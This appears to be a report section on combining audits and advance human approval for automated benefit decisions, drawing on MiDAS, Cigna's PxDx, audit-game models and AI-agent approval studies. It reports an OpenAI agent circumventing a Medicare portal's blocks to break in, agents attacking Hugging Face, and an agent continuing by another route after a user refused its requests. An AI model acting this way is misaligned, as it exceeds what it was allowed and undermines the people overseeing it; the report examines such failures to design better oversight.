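How quickly people got an answer depended partly on whether they complained. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how the agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman in December 2014. He protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. It cancelled the finding that September, almost ten months after the demand, and later returned the money. People who never appealed had to wait for the review, which the agency finished in August 2017, almost four years after the earliest findings.

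The US Social Security Administration has four years to reopen a determination for good cause. A review on Michigan's timetable would have reached the oldest cases only about two months before that limit.

Compensation beyond a refund took even longer. Bauserman sued in September 2015, and the state disputed his right to damages until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in his favour in July 2022. The parties then agreed on $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud* reports that more than 3,000 people were to share the money. The average payment therefore could not exceed about $6,700.

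The settlement covered only people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015, because claimants had six months from their first loss to bring a claim, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022). It therefore excluded the people who had waited longest, including anyone whose wages the agency first took in 2014, however wrong the finding against them.

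### Repairing the system

The review also helped to identify what had gone wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the first 6,872 reversals among the cases in which staff had played some part:

- In 72%, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter.
- In 15%, it reached the claimant and obtained new information.
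- In 7.5%, it had received relevant information after the decision but had not used it.
- In 5%, there had been no overpayment at all.
- In 0.5%, the state's hearing office had sent the case back.

This was the same averaging mistake as Robodebt's, but over a quarter instead of a year. It could produce odd records, such as the agency's finding that Khadija Cole, another claimant in the federal case, had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014. Someone reading that one notice might have become suspicious, but it took thousands of cases to establish how much of the problem came from averaging.

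The agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015 and put people back in charge. But the 44% reversal rate for cases with an investigator suggests that this was not enough. The court explains that staff could decide cases using the same "logic trees" as the software, and an official who has to follow a bad rule will repeat its errors. Cwiek (2016) reports an agency statement that staff now contact the claimant or employer for more information where necessary, which was probably the more useful change.

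MiDAS did keep one record that helped establish who had decided what, a log with the word "batch" beside any stage of a case that the software had changed by itself. An agency witness reviewed Mendyk's file and testified that an examiner had made the fraud determinations. But the log had "batch" beside the changes that issued the determinations and closed the cases. These changes happened within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

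A repair may also cover only the fault that prompted the audit. Correcting fraud findings evidently did not fix how the agency collected debts. The agency had taken Bauserman's refund while his protest was pending. In the months after the pandemic began in 2020, it again tried to recover overpaid benefits, sometimes without checking whether people had appealed, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Approval of $55M Michigan class-action lawsuit involving unemployment payments delayed a month*. That led to another settlement, for $55 million.

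Repairing an AI agent is easier in one respect, because a change to its instructions applies to every future claim at once. The agency still has to search for past decisions that may need correcting. If it discovers that one version of the disability agent misread handwritten forms, it needs to find every claim that version refused with such a form in the file. If the log doesn't record which version handled each claim, the agency will have to review far more cases.

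### Eighty-four days in the Medicare case

Even a prompt audit does little for the people affected if nobody tells them the result. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This was an unauthorised action, not a decision on anyone's claim, but the dates are unusually well documented, most of them in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026).

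| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency | 89 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | 98 |

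The agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. The portal blocked some of its requests, and the agent got around the blocks. OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate statistics and the names of internal files, and that the company's review found no evidence of access to patient records.

*Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Australian government systems had not detected the breach. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found it during a review of its models' past activity, which it had started after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face and other targets. The retrospective audit therefore found a breach that the victim's own monitoring had missed, but it depended on the company that had caused the breach and on an unrelated incident that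 prompted the company to look.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the 30 days between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". It is reasonable for a company to check the facts before blaming its own system for a break-in, but OpenAI could have sent a preliminary warning and corrected it later. It eventually emailed a public mailbox for disclosures, and Services Australia took another five days to pass the news on.

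The delay seems to have done little damage in this case. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", and the responsible minister asked for the data to move to a better-protected site.

For a benefit claim, the same delay could make someone lose a right. Suppose the notice refusing the warehouse worker's claim is dated 18 June. Including the five days for delivery, the worker has 65 days to ask for reconsideration, until 22 August. If the agency's auditors find the error on day 54, the worker still has 11 days. But if they spend 30 days confirming it before they write to the worker, the letter goes out 19 days after the deadline. The worker then depends on the agency being willing to reopen the case or accept a late request. An agency should therefore warn the claimant as soon as it has good reason to suspect an error.

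### Audit games

An audit can also prevent violations if people expect it. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game between an auditor and someone who might break the rules, such as a hospital employee tempted to read patients' files. The auditor first commits to a penalty and a probability of inspecting each possible target. The employee observes both and then chooses the most profitable violation, or none.

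In the simplest case, a violation brings a gain $g$, the penalty is $F$, and $p$ is the chance that the auditor detects the violation. Obeying the rules is at least as good as breaking them when

$$g - pF \le 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p \ge \frac{g}{F}$$

If a violation gains someone 100 and the penalty is 1,000, an audit needs at least a 10% chance of detecting the violation to deter it. If reviewers recognise only half the violations they see, they must inspect 20% of cases to reach that chance. If violators who are caught also lose the gain, the required chance of detection falls slightly, to 100/1,100, or 9.1%.

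Violations that bring larger gains take higher detection rates to deter. Suppose three equally common violations bring gains of 300, 100 and 20, again with a penalty of 1,000. Deterring all three takes detection rates of 30%, 10% and 2%. If the auditor can only achieve rates that total 25%, a violator's largest expected gain is lowest when the rates are 22.5% for the first, 2.5% for the second and zero for the third. The first two then have an expected gain of 75 each, and the third has a gain of 20. Blocki and colleagues prove that optimal strategies generally follow this pattern, in which the auditor either ignores a violation or makes it exactly as attractive as the violator's best option.

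Real auditors cannot always shift their effort freely between targets. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends the model to several auditors who can each inspect only certain targets. A benefits office, for example, might have doctors who can check medical findings but not payments.

Raising the penalty to 10,000 would cut the necessary detection rate to 1%, so harsh penalties could take the place of inspections. The 2013 model makes this substitution less attractive because it includes the harm that penalties do, such as the lost productivity of a frightened workforce.

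#### False accusations

Two papers from 2026 disagree about how far an auditor should go. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study agents (people, not AI) who may misreport facts to obtain a benefit, such as Supplemental Security Income, an American benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. In their model, the agency announces how often it will audit each kind of claim, and applicants respond in whatever way is worst for the agency. They prove that higher penalties or cheaper audits can only improve the result for the agency and for social welfare.

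*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) finds instead that welfare rises with the intensity of auditing up to a point and then falls. The results differ mainly because only people who misreported pay a penalty in the model by Das and colleagues, whereas Ebrahimi and Franceschetti allow audits to accuse honest people. In their model, if false accusations cost the firm nothing, it does best by auditing lightly and punishing harshly, while someone concerned with everyone's welfare would audit more and punish less.

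MiDAS is a strong reason to prefer the second assumption. It imposed penalties of up to four times the overpayment, and the agency later reversed its findings in 85% of the unappealed, fully automated cases. The theorem about higher penalties doesn't apply to systems like MiDAS.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also consider people who can meet a requirement either honestly or by faking it. In their example, an honest improvement costs 0.6, a fake costs 0.2, and someone caught faking loses 2. The expected cost of faking is $0.2 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.3$ with a 5% chance of detection and 1.0 with a 40% chance. Faking is cheaper than improving honestly only when the chance of detection is below 20%.

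Similarly, an agency under audit can either improve its agent's decisions or train the agent to write records that look better. If auditors rarely check the records against outside facts, the second option may be much easier.

### Experiments with real audits

These models assume that people know the odds and calculate correctly. Two field experiments tested what happens when they face real audits.

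Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. The usual chance of a government audit was 4%, but Olken told a random selection of the villages that theirs would be 100%. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads to estimate what they had really cost. The share of spending that went missing fell by about 8 percentage points, from somewhat more than a quarter.

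The reduction is worthwhile, but most of the losses remained even though an audit was certain. An audit leads to a penalty only if the auditor finds proof and someone acts on it, so the $p$ in the formula can be far below the audit rate. Some of the misconduct also seems to have changed form, since villages expecting an audit gave more project jobs to relatives of the people in charge.

In Gujarat, in western India, factories chose and paid the private firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories there. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and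 had other people repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid the auditors for accuracy.

The reformed auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Because the reforms were introduced together, the experiment cannot show which mattered most. But it is good evidence that an auditor's independence can affect how the audited organisation behaves as well as how accurate the report is.

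More inspections don't always help much. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same researchers doubled the rate of official inspections at some Gujarat factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. They estimate that inspections of factories chosen by the regulator would reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

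### When the decider is a model

A fine can't deter the disability agent directly, because the agent has no money to lose. Warning it about audits may not help much, since the models that Gema and colleagues tested did not reliably reveal more when told that someone would monitor them. The penalty has to fall on the operator, who chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides how much to spend on testing.

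The Gujarat factories are a better comparison here than the hospital employee, because they were organisations that could invest in improving and did so when auditors reported more honestly. The 10% threshold also carries over, but only if the penalty applies to something the operator controls.

Suppose the company running the disability agent saves $100 per claim by skipping a check of the medical file, which causes 5 more wrong determinations per 100 claims. If the company pays $1,000 for each missing check that an auditor finds, a 10% chance of detection is enough to cancel the saving. If it pays $1,000 only for each wrong determination, skipping the check adds an expected penalty of $50 per claim even when the auditor finds every error, so the company still saves money. To cancel the saving, the penalty would have to be $2,000 per error with perfect detection, or $20,000 with 10% detection.

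Auditing a model has an advantage of scale, though. If the company omits the check on 10,000 claims, it saves $1 million. An auditor who inspects 100 files and fines the company $1,000 for each collects only $100,000, which is too little to deter it. But the same software handled all 10,000 claims, so if every file in a random sample of 100 lacks the check, that is strong evidence that the rest lack it too. If the law lets the auditor extend the fine to all of them, the company owes $10 million. If 10,000 separate officials had handled the claims, the same sample would not prove that any particular official outside it had omitted the check.

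For a payout to deter carelessness, whoever pays must also be able to change the system, because an official or supplier who expects someone else to pay has less reason to be careful. In Michigan the state paid the $20 million settlement. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sutton, 2023), a federal appeals court ruled in favour of two agency supervisors because the remaining claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law. Two of the contractors argued that they had only carried out the agency's policies. The district court refused to dismiss the case against them on that ground, but this settled only that the claimants could sue them.

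Penalties can also discourage an operator from looking for its own errors. Suppose an operator would pay $1,000 if outsiders discovered a violation and $200 if it reported the violation itself. Reporting saves it money, on average, only if outsiders have more than a 20% chance of discovering the violation. In the Medicare case, the government's systems had detected nothing. A regulator that relies on operators to report violations therefore needs its own inspections, and could increase the penalty for each day an operator waits to report a violation it has discovered. OpenAI would then have paid extra for the last 30 of the 84 days.

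## What does approval before binding effect add, and where does it fail?

An audit that finds a wrong refusal can at best undo it. An approval step lets a person correct the refusal while it is still a draft, so the claimant never receives it.

When Seck's system, Cognitive Core, refers a case to a person, it suspends the case and puts it in a queue. The case stays suspended until a reviewer takes it on, examines it, and approves or rejects it, or until a time limit runs out. It can then resume or end. The software does not allow a stage to be skipped, and it writes every change to a hash-chained log.

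If time runs out before the official decides, that must not count as consent. The official must also approve the exact text of the notice, since otherwise the agent could mail a different version. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose software that carries out exactly the act a person approved and records the approval under that person's name.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) classifies the controls in current agent products. Of these, only approval during the run pauses the agent until a person decides. Some products let the reviewer edit the action as well as accept or refuse it. An official with that option could correct the agent's finding on remaining capacity without sending the whole claim back.

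### Eleven insurance appeals

Seck tested Cognitive Core on appeals against American health insurers' refusals to authorise treatment. The correct decision could be to overturn the refusal, uphold it, overturn it in part, or send it back because the insurer's notice was defective.

After working through an appeal, the system assigns it to one of four tiers, which either release the determination ("auto" and "spot check") or hold it for a person ("gate" and "hold"). The system queues a tenth of the spot-check cases for later review. It can raise the tier that the agency set for that kind of case but cannot lower it. Because a model's reported confidence may be too high, the software itself calculates some of the evidence used to choose the tier, such as the share of required sources that returned any data.

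Two simpler systems decided the same appeals. ReAct, as Seck set it up, was one long prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model. Plan-and-Solve had the same model write a plan and then follow it. Both had the same files and background knowledge as Cognitive Core, but no way to refer a case to anyone.

| Right answer | Cases | Cognitive Core right | Cognitive Core held for a person | ReAct right | Plan-and-Solve right |
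|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overturn the refusal | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Uphold it | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Send it back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Overturn it in part | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 11 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

Seck reports that Cognitive Core got ten of eleven answers right (91%), ReAct six (55%) and Plan-and-Solve five (45%). The individual results show one fewer right answer for each system: nine (82%), five (45%) and four (36%). They also show six silent errors for ReAct and seven for Plan-and-Solve, where Seck reports five and six. Cognitive Core had no silent errors on either count, because it held both of its wrong answers for a person.

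In 11 of their 13 errors, the simpler systems wrongly overturned a refusal outright. In one case, the patient had not yet tried enough medication to meet the insurer's criteria. This fact appeared in both systems' written analyses, but both overturned the refusal anyway. An auditor who compared the reasons with the outcome would notice the contradiction, but by then the insurer would have authorised the treatment.

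Cognitive Core's internal checks also made an answer worse once. In an appeal about surgery at two levels of the neck, the system's first answer was right, since the evidence supported surgery at only one level. A later step, which challenges the conclusion, found fault with this answer, and the system changed it to a full reversal. The new answer failed the same challenge, so the system sent the case to a person.

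This evidence is thin because Seck worked alone, designed the system, and chose the cases to expose the faults the design was meant to fix. Seck acknowledges in the paper that 11 cases are too few to support general claims about accuracy.

The lack of silent errors is also less impressive than it looks. The simpler systems could not refer a case to anyone, so all their errors were bound to be silent. Cognitive Core held seven of the 11 cases, and if it had picked seven at random, both errors would have been among them 38% of the time (7/11 × 6/10). All four determinations it released were right, but with so few, the true error rate among released cases could be as high as 53% (at 95% confidence). No person reviewed the seven held cases, so it is unknown what a reviewer would have done with the two errors that reached the queue.

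### Two hundred errors and a thousand hours

How many errors an approval step prevents depends on the reviewer. Suppose the disability agent makes 10,000 determinations a year, 200 of them wrong, and the agency has 1,000 hours for review. It can spend six minutes approving each determination, or it can let them all take effect and spend an hour on each file in a 10% spot check. Suppose also that reviewers catch 40% of errors in six minutes and 80% in an hour.

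| | Approval of everything | Spot check of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Files reviewed | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors among them | 200 | 20 |
| Errors found | 80 | 16 |
| Errors stopped before they bind | 80 | 0 |
| Errors still standing after correction | 120 | 184 |

Approval is clearly better for this year's claimants. The spot check may do more for next year's, because a reviewer with an hour can look for the cause of an error. If one of the 16 errors comes from how the agent reads handwritten forms, and fixing that fault prevents 100 later errors, the spot check prevents more errors than approval. But if the chance of finding such a cause is $q$, the spot check prevents $100q$ errors on average, which is more than approval's 80 only if $q$ is above 0.8.

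Approvers could find the cause too. They reject 80 wrong drafts, five times as many as the spot check finds, so the agency has more examples to learn from if somebody collects the rejections and looks for a pattern. If officials only correct each draft, the agent will keep making the same mistake.

Approval delays all 9,800 correct determinations. If reviewers wrongly reject 1% of them, that adds 98 mistakes for someone to correct.

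Holding only the riskier cases for approval is often a better use of reviewers' time. If departures from the reference structure appear in 60% of wrong determinations and 20% of right ones, as in the earlier example, the agency would hold 2,080 files containing 120 of the errors. The 1,000 hours would then allow 29 minutes per file. If reviewers caught 65% of errors at that pace, they would stop 78, almost as many as by reviewing every file, and 79% of claimants would not have to wait. The 80 errors in the released files would take effect without review, so the agency would still need to spot-check those files.

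### Approval in 1.2 seconds

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, compared with 30,000 hours if they had spent six minutes on each claim.

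The process, which Cigna calls PxDx, used a list of the tests and treatments the company accepts for each diagnosis. Software flagged claims that did not fit the list, and company doctors signed the refusals in batches. Former employees said the doctors did not open patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to submit 50 refusals. According to company records, one doctor refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022.

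One of the patients, Nick van Terheyden, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records did not show an earlier deficiency, which only a test could have revealed. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the file and found that the test was justified. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal.

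A record of such a refusal might look valid, with a named doctor, a signature and a date. An auditor would have to compare the times of many signatures to discover that the doctor had approved it without a real review, much as the times in MiDAS's log showed which fraud findings the software had made alone.

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that PxDx was created to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that patients had already been treated by the time of the review. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke the federal law on employee benefits. A judge had dismissed parts of the lawsuit in March 2025 but let others proceed, partly because Cigna's own terms called for a doctor to judge whether care was necessary, according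 to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence, and their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) proposed a timetable, running to March 2027, for arguments about a class action. No court has yet decided whether Cigna broke the law.

Cigna allowed more time for requests to approve treatment in advance. A later ProPublica report, which PNHP republished, describes company dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for such a request. Some of the company's doctors complained that they could not do a good job in that time.

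### Deference and fatigue

People with more time may still follow the software. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms and gave them suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

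An official who reads "can do sedentary work" before opening the medical file is in a similar position. The agency could ask officials, at least in a sample of cases, to record their own finding before seeing the agent's. This would take longer, but it would give the agency an independent opinion to compare with the agent's.

Frequent requests make approval an even weaker check. Programmers who use AI agents may have to approve dozens or hundreds of actions a day, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the resulting loss of attention "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests.

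That figure alone proves little, because most of the requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. The same article describes a more informative experiment. The company hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study, and partway through each session replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

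If benefit officials did no better than the testers, requiring their approval for all 10,000 determinations would stop 27 of the 200 errors instead of 80. Officials might well do better, since the testers were working on an artificial project and had little at stake. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing these approval requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the drop within sessions is harder to dismiss, because it compares testers only with other testers.

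An agency could test how well its own officials catch errors by planting wrong drafts in the approval queue, as it might when testing its auditors.

Many programmers stop reviewing altogether. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Anthropic's coding agent let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever that file contains.

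An approval screen for benefits decisions could have the same fault. If it shows the official only a well-written refusal and an approval button, the official won't learn from it that the agent never read the scan on page 310.

How an agency asks for approval may matter too. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3% of the agent's requests for single actions. Some of this gap is probably because people have stronger opinions about plans. But an official would probably pay more attention to one question about the whole claim than to 20 questions about individual steps.

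Refusing permission does not always stop an agent either. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026) describes an agent that carried on by another route after a user refused several of its requests. A disability agent might similarly answer each rejected draft with new reasons for denying the same claim, so the agency could take the claim away from the agent after rejecting a second draft.

Blycha and colleagues suggest controlling how many cases an agent refers to a person. If it refers too many, the software narrows what the agent may do or requires a second approver. Because each approval carries a name, an auditor could also identify officials who approve everything. These precautions are sensible, but Blycha and colleagues have not tested them and accept that their design does not address the quality of a person's judgement.

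The usual alternative is approval by another model. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often offer nothing else, and that users may have little or no control over the reviewing model. A model doesn't tire after 50 requests, but if it shares the agent's blind spots, it will approve the mistakes that most need stopping.

### Rules that only a finished run can settle

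Even a perfect reviewer cannot enforce some rules through advance approval. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) explains why, using a monitor that watches a program step by step and halts it before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation becomes certain at a specific step and nothing afterward can undo it.

Let $P$ be the set of runs that the rule permits, and $\sigma[..i]$ the first $i$ steps of a run $\sigma$. The condition is

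$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin P$$

In words, if a run breaks the rule, there is a step $i$ after which every possible continuation $\tau$ also breaks it. The rule "never mail a refusal without an official's consent" meets this condition, because an unauthorised mailing is a violation whatever happens next. The rule "cite a source after every search" does not, because the citation could always come later. This is why AgentLTL's blocking could enforce only some of its rules.

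An agency can often avoid the problem by attaching the rule to the last action before the decision takes effect. For example, "Do not mail the notice until every search has a citation" meets the condition. This is a good reason to require approval right before the notice is mailed, when almost the whole run can be checked, in addition to any approvals for earlier actions that have their own effects.

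Approval before binding effect still cannot enforce two kinds of rule. One requires something to happen after the notice, such as sending claimants their records within 30 days of a request. A monitor can halt the agent on day 29, but that only makes a late reply more likely. The other applies across many cases, such as a rule against discrimination, which the agent can break without any single refusal standing out. An auditor can check both kinds of rule later.

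### Approving rules in place of cases

Reviewing cases one by one is tedious partly because the same questions recur. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) explores a way for experts to answer each question once.

Their subject is kidneys from deceased donors. In the United States in 2023, nearly 30% of these kidneys never reached a patient. Organisations offer each kidney to patients in a fixed order, and it deteriorates while they search for a recipient. Offering it out of order may save it, but passes over people higher on the list.

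The researchers had software learn if-then rules from past cases. Each rule covers a group of similar kidneys and gives a range for $p$, the chance that someone accepts the kidney within the first 100 offers. They treated moving a kidney needlessly as half as bad as keeping a hard-to-place kidney in sequence. Keeping it in sequence is then the better choice when

$$1-p \le 0.5\,p, \quad\text{or}\quad p \ge \tfrac{2}{3}$$

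A rule decides a case only if its entire 99% confidence interval lies on one side of two-thirds. The software learned two sets of rules by different methods. The system defers the case if neither set can decide or if the two disagree.

The 113 rules were enough to decide 93.5% of cases in a test set of 21,574 kidneys. An expert would have one rule to read for about every 190 kidneys in the set.

One rule covers kidneys that have good overall scores but come from donors with very high creatinine, a sign of kidney injury, and a recorded cause of death other than lack of oxygen. The range for $p$ is 16% to 53%, so the rule moves these kidneys out of sequence. Recent studies suggest that kidneys with this sort of injury can last as long as others after a transplant. A reviewer who knows those studies might reverse the rule, which would change the result for every kidney it covers.

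In the trial, however, the reviewer was an AI agent, not a clinician. Of the 113 rules, it kept 62, referred 43 to doctors for decisions on individual kidneys, and proposed reversing eight. If its advice was sound, 81% of all test kidneys would still be eligible for automatic decisions. The deferred kidneys also went to another model instead of a person. Nobody has yet shown that experts read that many rules more attentively than they read cases.

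A plausible rule can also perform poorly. The system's decisions matched what had happened to the kidneys about 85% of the time when both sets of rules agreed. When only one set could reach a decision, the system was right 57% of the time with one set and 61% with the other. An expert who approves rules therefore needs to know how each one performs.

For benefits, one good decision about a rule before it takes effect can prevent many errors. Anyone with the authority to reject Robodebt's averaging rule could have prevented hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts. But the Ombudsman examined the rules and did not object to averaging. Approving a rule also doesn't prevent errors caused by false inputs, such as the wrong employment dates in Ms H's case.

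A language model also has no list of rules to approve, so officials would have to write limits for it. Blycha and colleagues compare this to setting in advance the prices at which to buy and sell shares. They acknowledge that such limits can omit something important. A cap on the value of each sale and a list of approved customers would still allow prices that mislead those customers.

### Requiring evidence from someone else

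*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) instead proposes letting the agent reason freely but blocking certain actions unless it has signed evidence from independent sources. The approach is based on how institutions already treat doctors. In the United States, a doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for interactions with other drugs and a valid registration, but nobody has to inspect the doctor's thinking.

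For an AI agent, the process has four steps:

1. The agent declares what it wants to do. A central service gives it a random identifier for that one action and a list of the evidence it needs.
2. The agent asks each source to confirm one fact. The source signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The service checks the signatures, the identifier and the expiry times, and makes sure nothing is missing. It then applies a fixed rule to the facts.
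4. If the rule permits the action, the service carries it out or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. Otherwise nothing happens.

The agent can collect the evidence but cannot forge it, because it does not have the sources' keys. It also cannot reuse an old answer for a new case.

In the warehouse worker's claim, the agency could require the hospital's system to confirm, on the day of the refusal, the date of the latest scan. If the agent's file did not include that scan, the service would not mail the notice. This would catch a missing scan that a tired official would probably overlook and a comparison with the agent's own log would probably not reveal. Similarly, a rule requiring an employer's figure for every fortnight would have stopped Robodebt's averaging.

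The method works for facts that someone else can confirm. No outside source can certify that a particular claimant can adjust to other work, so a person would still have to make the judgement at the centre of the disability claim. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges other limits. A source can sign something false, a fact can change before the signature expires, and the rule itself may be wrong. An agent might also reach a harmful result through a series of steps that each pass. Collecting the evidence may take more time and money than routine actions justify. The method has a prototype and some worked examples so far, but no one has measured how many errors it stops.

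### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These include systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits on behalf of a public authority (Nowak, 2026, *AllotNet*). The article should therefore cover a European counterpart of the disability agent from December 2027.

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. This is the weaker of Seck's two arrangements, in which people can override a result but it can take effect without their approval. For remote biometric identification, the Act also prohibits anyone from acting on a match until two qualified people have separately confirmed it, unless an exception for policing, migration or border control applies.

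Nowak's own design, a model for ranking households that need humanitarian aid, follows a stricter rule than Article 14. The software may queue households for human review but may not reject any by itself. A benefits office that adopted this rule could let its agent grant claims but would need a person to decide every refusal.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closer to requiring approval before a decision takes effect. It sorts federal departments' systems into four levels by how serious their impact is and how easily it can be reversed. Software may decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV, where the effects are difficult or impossible to reverse.

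Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exemptions, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision, but this may happen after the decision has taken effect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as a list of conditions under which organisations may make fully automated decisions.

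Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities makes it harder for an organisation to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding a signature. Under the guidance, human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that the agency's score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan.

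By the same reasoning, a benefits office could not avoid Article 22 merely by having an official sign whatever its agent proposes. A regulator would need the office's approval log to detect this, including how long each approval took and how often the official disagreed with the agent.

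## How do other regulated fields divide the work between approval and audit?

Officials were deciding what to approve in advance and what to audit later long before AI agents existed. This section covers six fields that combine the two in quite different ways, starting with the one the disability agent would join.

### Disability benefits

State agencies make most of the first decisions on US Social Security disability claims. Federal staff then check some of them before the government pays anything, in what the Social Security Administration calls "pre-effectuation review". This is approval before effect, because an award under review waits until the reviewer has finished. The Social Security Act requires the agency to review at least half of the states' awards and, where feasible, to choose those most likely to be wrong. The reviewer works from the state examiner's file and applies the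 same five-step sequence the examiner used.

According to the Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*, reviewers examined 354,496 disability awards in fiscal 2024, 51.3% of the total. They returned 14,616 (4.1%) to the states for correction, and the agency expected 5,707 (1.6%) to become refusals. Both rates have fallen slightly. The agency reported 4.7% and 2.0% for fiscal 2022, and 4.3% and 1.7% for fiscal 2023.

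The targeting seems to work. Reviewers examined 72% of awards to claimants who qualified for both the insurance benefit and the means-tested one, and expected to change 2.2% of the awards they examined. For the insurance benefit alone, they examined 44% and expected to change 1.5%.

A review costs about $170. The programme cost $74 million in 2024, including appeals, and the agency estimates that it will save $919 million over the claimants' lifetimes. But the agency also expects appeals to restore about 45% of the awards that the reviewers took away, leaving about 3,140 of the 5,707 new refusals in place. Claimants can bring new evidence on appeal, so the reviewers were not necessarily wrong in every case, but an approval step clearly adds some errors.

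#### The missing refusals

The requirement to review half covers only awards. The agency checks samples of refusals in its ordinary quality control, but the Act sets no similar minimum for them. A reasonable argument for this difference is that a refused claimant can appeal, whereas nobody appeals against an award they should not have received. That argument fails for people like the warehouse worker, who assumes the refusal is correct and lets the appeal deadline pass.

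Suppose the disability agent grants 4,000 claims and refuses 6,000, and gets 2% of each wrong. That makes 80 wrong awards and 120 wrong refusals. A review of a random half of the awards would cover about 40 of the wrong awards and none of the wrong refusals.

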